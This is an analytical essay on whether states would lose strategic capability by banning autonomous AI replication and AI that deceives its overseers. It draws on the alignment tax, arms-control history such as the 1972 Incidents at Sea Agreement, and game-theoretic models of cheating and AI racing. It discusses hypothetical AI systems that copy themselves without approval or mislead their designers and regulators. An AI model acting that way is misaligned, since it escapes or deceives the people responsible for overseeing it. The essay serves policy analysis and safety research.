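# Whether forgoing autonomous replication and deceptive AI costs states strategic capability

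## What would states give up, and how is the cost counted?

A red line in artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on how AI systems behave or are used that states or developers agree not to cross. Scientists and campaigners have proposed several since 2024, including two that concern systems escaping human control. The first would forbid autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human approval. Drafters usually extend this ban to autonomous self-improvement, in which a system makes itself or its successors more capable without human approval. The second would forbid deceptive AI, which misleads its own developers, operators or regulators.

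A government weighing these limits has to ask what strategic capability it would lose. Strategic capability is military, intelligence, economic or technological power that matters relative to rival states. The government's compliance cost is everything it gives up by keeping the agreement, including the expense of proving that it complies.

### The wording of the proposals

The older text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued in Beijing in March 2024. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the participants then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm.

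The scientists proposed to rule out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as copying. On deception, they proposed to rule out any system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or ability to cross the statement's other red lines, which cover replication, the undue pursuit of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

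The line on deception is therefore narrow. A system that lies about a budget does not cross it. The phrase "designers or regulators" also does not clearly cover operators, since an army that runs a private company's model neither designed nor regulates it. A state that wanted to forbid AI that deceives the state's own commanders would need broader wording than the Beijing scientists chose.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a civil-society campaign whose supporters include former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It opened on 22 September 2025 with a press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), which urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The call does not list prohibitions, but its organisers give examples in their answers to common questions, and say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any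 specific line. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the Beijing wording, this version allows small improvements and requires only a human's permission, not a human's help as well.

The two texts differ on deception. The campaign's only example that mentions deceiving people concerns systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human". It has no example about misleading overseers, although the call cites deceptive behaviour by existing systems as a reason for urgency. Two public texts therefore support the limit on replication, but only one supports the limit on deceptive AI. There is also more agreement on the general subject than on the wording. The campaign's organisers report that loss of control came up independently at every workshop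 they held, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which records one of those meetings, cautions that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

### What a system can do, what it tends to do, and who ordered it

Both versions of the replication line concern what a system is able to do. Researchers who test AI systems separate this from what a system is disposed to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of a task if it would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions, and defines its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a biological weapon and still refuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can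 do under ideal conditions, and propensities as what it tends to do in actual use, with real prompts and with safety mechanisms switched on.

How much states would give up depends largely on whether a treaty forbids the ability to self-replicate or the disposition to do so. Copying a program to another machine, starting it and keeping it running is routine work for a system administrator. An AI agent that can do this for ordinary software could in principle do it for its own files, if it got hold of them. Developers would have to strip out skills that companies and armies want in order to remove the ability, but they could target the disposition by training the system not to use those skills on itself unless asked.

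States would give up even less if "able" described the system in its surroundings. On that reading, a model whose files sit on a locked server is not able to copy itself, whatever its skills. But the testers' definition disregards unfavourable background conditions such as a locked server, so on that definition the model still has the capability. Negotiators would have to settle which reading they meant before anyone could estimate what states would lose by accepting the limit.

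A ban on dispositions would take less away from a state than a ban on capabilities, but inspectors would find it harder to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for both dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them, but describes the science of both as immature. Developers often discover unexpected propensities only after they have released a system. The worst behaviour found in testing is also only a lower bound on how badly the system might behave. The added work of proving compliance may therefore offset part of the benefit to a state of keeping the capability.

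The same problem arises with deception. A system that can explain to a minister what a foreign general probably believes, and why, has much of the skill it would need to mislead the minister. If the Beijing line banned that skill, it would rule out many useful systems. But the line can be read more narrowly, because it includes the word "consistently". Whether a system can consistently fool its regulators depends partly on the regulators, so better tests could stop it from doing so without reducing its skills.

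Whether the operator ordered the act also matters. Engineers who tell a system to install itself on a thousand servers have approved the copying, so neither text prohibits it, as long as a person also assists, which the Beijing wording requires. For deception, the target matters too. Commanded deception is deception of an adversary that an AI system carries out on its operators' instructions and with their knowledge, such as feeding false radio traffic to an enemy's analysts. The Beijing wording doesn't prohibit this, because the enemy neither designed the system nor regulates it.

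The Global Call's other examples include bans on human impersonation and on using superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations, including through influence operations against elections. These bans would cover operations that a government orders, because they contain no exception for them. The World Economic Forum (2025) separates red lines on harmful uses of AI by humans from red lines on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the behaviours. An order from the operator means an act is no longer autonomous behaviour, but it does not excuse a prohibited use. Foreign inspectors remain an awkward case because they are both regulators and officials of a rival state.

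### The alignment tax

Part of the compliance cost comes from building systems that behave as the agreement requires. AI researchers call the general form of this cost the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost, or the extra money or time spent, in making an AI system that does what its operators intend, compared with one built without that care. The phrase dates from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano spoke of a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary, *alignment tax*).

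AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* names two limiting cases. Under "No Tax", developers lose nothing by aligning a system, so they have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no system at all. If the first case held for honesty towards overseers, a state would give up nothing by banning deceptive AI. If the second held, the ban would amount to a ban on advanced AI. Almost everyone expects the truth to lie somewhere between, so the size of the tax is worth measuring.

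Christiano also distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax: companies and governments can find the will to accept it, or researchers can find methods that reduce it. An international agreement works mainly in the first way, by giving each party some assurance that the others are accepting the tax too.

A fair estimate of what a red line costs, however, leaves out money that states would spend on safe AI anyway. Commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post that accompanied the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano applied the tax to alignment and not to competence. Keeping an unmanned submarine from running aground is a matter of competence, and a navy would pay for it whether or not its government had signed an agreement.

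Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, broke the tax down further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His figures come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They are now out of date, but his categories are still in use.

- **Performance tax:** the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one. OpenAI saw InstructGPT's scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original kind of training data back in.
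- **Development tax:** the researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the delay between having a raw model and having one fit for release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. With the tools already built, Leike's team could later produce a fairly good model within three.

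Leike proposed converting a performance tax into the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a raw language model is not trained to be helpful. Leike warned that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

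All these figures depend on how much alignment the developer was aiming for. A company that does very little will report a very small tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by fixing the safety level first. For each category of risk it sets a target, consisting of a test and a tolerance, and the alignment tax is the capability a model loses on the way to that target. A toy model in the same paper describes what is left over:

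H = 1 − B/N

Here N is the model's capability, B is the accumulated burden of correcting it, and H is the "headroom", the share of capability that corrections have not used up. With N at 100 and B at 10, headroom is 90 percent. If B grows in proportion to N, headroom stays at 90 percent. If B grows more slowly, the share lost to corrections shrinks as models improve, and if it grows faster, corrections eventually use up all the capability. Failures that the tests miss use up no headroom, so a state with poor tests could believe it had made its model honest with little loss of capability when the model was not honest.

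### Absolute and relative loss

How large a tax is acceptable depends on how much competition the buyer faces. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, since customers can easily switch to a competitor. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, which have no competitors. States are more like the company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that they try to preserve their relative power because no higher authority guarantees their safety, and that they do so more out of necessity than a wish to dominate.

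*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula. The security of state i, facing a rival j, is

U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where m is each state's AI capability and ψ, a number above zero, measures how heavily the rival's capability weighs. Suppose that ψ is 1, that the leading state has 100 units of capability and that its rival has 80. The leader's margin is 20. If the leader alone gives up 10 units to comply with a red line, its margin falls to 10. If both give up 10 units, the margin is still 20, and in relative terms the limit has cost the leader nothing. The result changes a little if each gives up 10 percent. The states then have 90 and 72 units, and the margin shrinks to 18, although the ratio between them is what it was. So even a perfectly equal tax can look unequal to the side that is ahead, depending on whether its planners think in differences or in ratios.

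The paper uses this formula to derive a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Each state cuts alignment to the lowest level it can get away with. This result depends on alignment slowing the growth of capability. If the tax is zero or negative, the dilemma disappears, because a state would gain nothing by skimping on alignment. Much of the disagreement about red lines is about whether alignment does slow capability growth.

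Political scientists have long debated how far relative losses prevent cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they impede cooperation when there are only two rivals, but matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still as the number of competitors grows. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to differences in what states want. Two countries dominate frontier AI, so it is close to the two-rival case in which Snidal found cooperation hardest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, and notes that each side's incentives to sign may depend sensitively on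 that gap.

States also weigh their benefits against their rivals'. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a leading state might refuse to share a safety method that required no sacrifice, for fear of helping its rival catch up.

### Two opposed answers

On one view, states would give up almost nothing by accepting these red lines. No government wants an AI system that spreads to new computers without permission or lies to the officials who run it, so a promise not to build one gives up nothing of value. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes tests of whether military AI is ready for use, and would have armed forces hold back any system until commanders are satisfied that it will pursue the right objectives in the right way. An army with that rule has already excluded most of what the red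 lines would forbid. People who take this view can also point to lasting agreements that required little sacrifice, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The opposite answer is that states would give up a lot by accepting the limits, even if nobody wants the forbidden behaviour for its own sake. The skills that let AI replicate and deceive also make it useful, training and oversight take money and months, and inspection may expose secrets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this view but records how widely it is held. It cites US Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris that only American leadership in AI could protect the country from "weaponized AI", and a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that whoever leads first gains advantages that compound until no one can overcome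 them. If that is right, a delay of a few months could set a state back by far more than those months, and a rival that cheated in secret would gain from it.

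## Did the Incidents at Sea Agreement last because it was cheap?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for how American and Russian warships and military aircraft behave when they meet on and over the high seas. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. Neither navy gave up a ship, a weapon or a patrol area to join. The agreement is an encouraging precedent for undemanding red lines on AI only if it lasted because it demanded so little, and the two navies had other reasons to keep it.

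### Collisions and talks

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from its coasts, and its ships began to meet American ones all over the world. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) sorts the resulting incidents into five kinds, following Sean Lynn-Jones. Captains made dangerous manoeuvres that forced other ships to turn away. Pilots buzzed ships by flying low over them. Crews simulated attacks by aiming guns or radars at the other side, fired live ammunition near foreign ships during exercises, and harassed each other in smaller ways, such as shining searchlights onto a ship's bridge. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker while it was protecting carrier operations in the Sea of Japan. In 1968 a Soviet bomber flew low over the carrier USS Essex, turned to make another pass, and crashed into the sea, killing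 its crew.

Much of the harassment at sea was deliberate. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, describes the incidents as a form of gunboat diplomacy and a way to learn how well the other side's ships and crews performed. A navy that stopped harassing its rival therefore gave up something, but not much compared with the risk of losing a ship or starting a war.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the talks went quickly because the participants were practical and avoided political publicity. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

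According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching the other side's vessels. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must use the greatest caution and prudence when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks against non-military ships.

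### What the negotiators left out

The Soviet negotiators wanted to fix minimum distances for encounters between ships and aircraft, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, concludes that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the subject. They never settled it, and in 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining that the agreement did not specify how close was too close.

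Both navies wanted to watch each other at close range, and minimum distances would have forced them to give up some of that surveillance, however carefully a pilot flew. The agreement instead left captains and pilots to judge what was safe.

The agreement restricted submarines even less. The only rule about them in the Federation of American Scientists' summary is to inform vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. The summary lists no limits on where a submerged submarine may go or how closely it may follow a ship. Chai describes "cat-and-mouse" games in which each side tested the other's submarines and its skill at hunting them. These games sometimes ended in collisions, but both navies would have lost useful intelligence if they had stopped. Chai's ideas for a similar agreement between China and Taiwan include procedures to prevent submarine collisions.

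The agreement also left the size, weapons and structure of both navies alone. It covered only their conduct at sea, so each side could still build whatever ships it liked and send them wherever the law of the sea allowed.

### How the navies handled violations

If a captain broke the rules, the other navy complained through the naval attaché in its capital. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents.

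The procedure survived a hard test in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States had sent the USS Harlan County to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American officials alleged six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and that two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then claim that the agreement had lapsed and needed renegotiating, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish hospitality.

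The complaints also changed behaviour on both sides. John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Soviets had objected to how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures in response. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

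It is less certain how far incidents fell. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that they fell substantially in the first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. These are judgements by people who ran or studied the agreement, not comparisons of counts from before and after 1972. Some of the early improvement may also have come from détente, the easing of tension in those years. The 1980s are better evidence, because relations were bad and the fleets met more often. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, found that both forces still behaved professionally in that decade, with small exceptions, while the agreement provided their only direct contact.

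### Other reasons for its success

Lynn-Jones titled his study of the agreement "A Quiet Success for Arms Control", and Chai lists lack of publicity as one of seven causes. The others are a mutual interest in preserving naval assets, simple rules, the professionalism of the naval officers who drafted them, careful preparation for the reviews, the ability to verify what had happened, and a common naval culture and vocabulary. Chai does not name low cost as a cause, although simple rules and mutual interest come close to it.

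A comparison with China helps to separate low cost from other explanations for why the agreement lasted, because the United States and China have adopted very similar rules. They set up annual naval consultations in 1998, and in 2014 they signed a memorandum that reused the 1972 agreement's language on simulated attacks, but dangerous encounters have continued. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) concluded two years before the memorandum that inadequate rules were not the problem. China regards American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, as hostile and illegal. Its ships and aircraft harass American ones to discourage that surveillance by making it riskier.

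The Soviet Union was in a different position by 1972. Redden and Saunders name three things that led to the agreement: both sides feared that an incident would escalate, their surveillance operations were becoming more alike, and détente was under way. A government that sends out many surveillance ships gains from rules that protect them. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) adds that both superpowers wanted free access to the world's oceans, while China and the United States interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways.

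The Soviet Union therefore gave up little by making these promises, but to keep much the same ones, China would have to give up one of its main ways of pushing American forces away from its coast. Having to give up so little does seem to have helped the 1972 agreement last, but how much each government gave up depended on what it wanted, so it can't be judged from the text alone.

Reciprocity mattered too, because each navy had ships and aircraft within reach of the other's. A Soviet captain who harassed an American destroyer could expect the Americans to do the same to Soviet ships. Privacy also made it easier to admit fault. Winkler, in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, recalls that the US Navy had a stamp reading "for US-USSR eyes only" for review documents. He doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying now, when each side tends to learn of an incident through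 social media. Privacy and the agreement's modest demands probably reinforced each other, since an admiral can more easily admit a pilot's mistake if his navy loses only some pride.

### A change in the form of confrontation

In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the historian Yuan Zhang argued from American records that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

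Later events partly support his view. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage there. The agreement's rules covered the high seas, so they didn't settle a dispute about territorial waters. The two governments had to negotiate a separate understanding on the law.

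Russian pilots have also tested the agreement's vague wording on distance. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. The following February another flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Negotiators had left out fixed distances to make the agreement acceptable, but Moss suggests that including them might have helped to avoid such passes.

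The agreement survived these episodes, and the two navies met to review it at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. Agreements that require states to give up little may last partly because states have little reason to leave them, even when they don't follow the rules very well.

### What high compliance can hide

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states keep most of their agreements even though they are rarely punished for violations. They concluded that breaches usually come from unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that the parties can deal with them by talking. The Incidents at Sea Agreement's annual naval reviews fit this description very well.

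Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the group had drawn the wrong lesson. They imagined a school board member who has cut funding for music. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that states promised what they would have done anyway.

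To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, states usually gain more by cheating, so deterring them takes a stronger threat of retaliation. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent.

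Arms control offers some evidence that states are more likely to keep agreements that require little of them. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, also signed in Moscow in May 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more and had the most violations. Japan, for instance, built the cruiser Atago 20 percent heavier than it had announced.

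Some deep agreements also had little enforcement, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues reply that the depth of such treaties is hard to judge, because the comparison is with a Soviet political system that no longer exists. That reply is weaker for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed.

By this measure the Incidents at Sea Agreement was shallow but not empty. Neither navy wanted collisions, so their officers would have avoided many risks without a treaty. But the two navies had harassed each other for years before 1972, and did so less afterwards. Downs and colleagues accept that a shallow treaty can be valuable, but deny that we can infer from its success how states would treat a more demanding one. A red line that required only what states already meant to do might last just as long, but its survival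 would be weak evidence about limits that required them to forgo a useful system.

### An agreement that was cheap for one side

States signed the Biological Weapons Convention weeks before the Moscow summit. The United States gave up little by joining. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military need for biological weapons in a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

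The convention gave the Soviet Union an unusual opportunity to secretly build weapons that its main rival, which had disarmed, could not match. The Soviet Union was also unlikely to be caught, because the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can turn to the United Nations Security Council (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*), but the Soviet Union held a veto there.

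The same two governments accepted both limits in the same year. The United States gave up little under either, and neither involved formal inspections. The Soviet Union mostly kept the naval agreement but broke the convention on a huge scale. Breaking the convention was both more tempting and easier to hide, so these two cases can't show which factor made the difference. American crews can see and film every harassing manoeuvre by the Chinese, yet the harassment continues, so being seen is not enough to make a state comply when it has a strong reason not to.

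The Soviet programme is a serious problem for the claim that states will observe limits without enforcement when they give up little by doing so. American officials could have judged correctly how much the United States gave up by complying and still have misjudged the convention, because what mattered was how much Moscow had to give up. The convention remains in force, so its survival doesn't prove that its members have obeyed it.

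### Military usefulness and the survival of limits

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties on cluster munitions. They found that success depends on how much states want a limit and whether the limit is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, which includes the suffering and instability it causes. Military value counts most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have come much closer to giving up chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

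This supports the view that limits hold better when they give up little military advantage, but most states also refrain from using chemical weapons, which are useful. Even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states hold back because of the suffering these weapons cause and because an enemy could reply in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. The Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad used it against his own people, who could not retaliate in kind. In these cases, fear of retaliation protected a limit that states might otherwise have abandoned because the weapons were useful.

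The limits that work tend to be simple, involve few countries and let each side see what the other is doing. Bans on a whole class of weapon have mostly lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing. Complicated treaties have worked between the United States and the Soviet Union, partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little or no effect on its success.

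Careful drafting can also reduce how much military capability a state gives up under a ban. The ban on blinding lasers covers weapons intended to blind people permanently but permits "dazzlers" that blind them for a short time, so armies can still stop an enemy soldier from seeing. A ban on autonomous replication could use the same method by exempting copies ordered by operators.

### From ships to models

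Several writers have proposed applying ideas from the 1972 agreement to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), discuss rules of the road for autonomous systems, markings to show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that such vehicles would not enter. These measures suit drones and unmanned ships, which meet foreign forces in the open much as destroyers do. A private channel would also help, because a government could use it to ask whether a drone was under orders when it crossed a border.

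Horowitz and Scharre warn that intent may be harder to judge with an autonomous vehicle than it was with a Soviet pilot. The vehicle can work as designed and still do something its commander would not have wanted, and foreign observers may be unable to tell whether anyone intended the act. Horowitz and Scharre also note that measures like the Incidents at Sea Agreement depend on shared interests. The major powers have no clearly shared interests in how states behave in cyberspace, and efforts to agree on norms there have made little progress.

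Red lines on autonomous replication and deceptive AI concern events that are mostly harder to see than incidents at sea. A sailor can photograph an aircraft passing 200 yards away, but nobody outside a laboratory can watch a model mislead the engineers testing it, and the engineers themselves may not notice. Inspectors with access to the model could learn more, but *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the openness that proves compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities to a rival.

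Replication would sometimes be visible. If copies of a model started running on computers in another country, that country's officials might find them and complain, as an attaché would after a near miss. An incident agreement could deal with such cases quite well. It would do much less about a state secretly building a self-copying or self-improving system on its own servers, where verification would be difficult for the same reason it was with the Soviet laboratories.

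Retaliation in kind would also be a weak threat. A harassed navy could harass the other side with little harm to itself, but a government that answered a violation by releasing an AI system it could not control would endanger its own people first. States would need some other penalty, and they could seldom use it if they could not detect violations. The agreement's history is therefore most reassuring about limits that neither government is tempted to break.

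## When does a compliance cost become a reason to cheat?

Whether a government is tempted to break a red line depends on what it would gain, what the forbidden system might do to the state that built it, and what other states would do if they found out. A simple model combines these. Suppose a state would gain G from a secret violation, measured in any convenient unit of strategic advantage. It expects harm H to itself from losing control of the system. Other states catch it with probability p, and their response then costs it S. The state complies when

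G < H + pS

G is smaller than the full compliance cost because a state that cheats in secret recovers the capability it promised to forgo but still has to receive inspectors and pay to appear compliant. Two examples with invented numbers show how the condition works.

- **A cheap limit:** G = 1 and H = 3. The state would lose two units by cheating even if nobody ever found out, so it complies without inspection.
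- **A tempting limit:** G = 10, H = 3 and S = 20. Undetected cheating would leave the state seven units better off. The expected penalty, 20p, outweighs that only if p exceeds 0.35.

Inspection can't protect every limit. If G were 25, the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because H and S add up to only 23. The ban on biological weapons was tempting for the Soviet Union to break. p was low because there were no inspectors, and S was low because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

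### Harm to others and harm that leaders overlook

H includes only the harm to the state that cheats. Suppose the system forbidden by the tempting limit would do 12 units of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it to the state that built it. If that state bore all the harm, it would comply without inspection, because the harm would exceed the 10 units it gains by cheating. Because it bears only three units, it cheats unless p exceeds 0.35. An undetected violation then leaves the violator seven units better off and the world as a whole two units worse off.

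The two red lines probably differ in how much of the harm falls on the state that crosses them. An AI system that misleads its operators mostly hurts the government that relies on it. A system that copies itself to new computers can spread abroad, and the state that released it may bear only a small part of the damage. If the gains were similar, a state would have more reason of its own to avoid deceptive AI than to avoid autonomous replication.

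Leaders also act on their estimate of H, which may be wrong. Under the cheap limit, an H of 3 might represent a 10 percent chance of damage worth 30. Advisers who put the chance at 3 percent would report an H of 0.9. That is less than G, so the state would cheat unless it feared being caught, even though the system would be just as dangerous. Under the tempting limit, leaders who ignored H would comply only if p exceeded 0.5.

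Leaders can misjudge G too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI don't last and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A government that cheated expecting a permanent advantage might hold its lead for less than a year.

### Why free restraint may still need an agreement

Red lines can be useful even when states lose little by observing them. One objection is that states will show restraint anyway if they lose nothing by it, and will break their promises if they lose a lot by keeping them. The first half of this objection would be right if every state had a G below its H, knew this, trusted that its rivals knew it too, and controlled everyone able to build the system, but these conditions often fail.

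Take uncertainty about the rival. Under the cheap limit, violating might be worth 1 if the rival complies but 5 if the rival is cheating, because the state would otherwise fall behind. H might also drop from 3 to 2, because the rival's system could cause the same disaster anyway. If r is the probability that the rival is cheating, and the state has no fear of being caught, it complies when

1 + 4r < 3 − r

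which means when r is below 0.4. A government that thought its rival as likely as not to be cheating would therefore cheat too, even if both countries would be better off complying.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a treaty needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that the hard part is giving both sides that assurance. When a limit gives up little capability, an agreement can provide this assurance by defining what counts as a violation and giving each government a way to check, which lowers r.

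Short-term pressure is another reason for an agreement. A leader may enjoy the gain from a violation this year and leave the harm to a successor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that an American ruling party is also competing to keep power in a four-year election cycle, so its decisions may go against the country's long-term interest. If leaders ignored four-fifths of an H of 3, they would count only 0.6. A treaty can add a penalty that arrives while they are still in office. Leaders may also have private reasons to hurry. A reader of the August essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever.

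Governments also depend on subordinates and companies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall that President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act quickly even if they couldn't reach him. He knew that a foolish act by a subordinate might start a war. An officer who lets an AI system copy itself freely to finish a mission would create a similar risk, because he gets the credit while the whole country bears the danger.

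Companies have the same incentive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a firm can rationally deploy AI agents that nobody has checked, because it keeps the profits while much of the risk falls on others. Even a government with no reason to cheat therefore needs rules for its own developers. It can impose them more easily if foreign developers face the same ones.

### Racing to the precipice

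Researchers have built more detailed models of how competition erodes safety. The earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

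A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own victory riskier, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost balance, at

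s = μ/(en)

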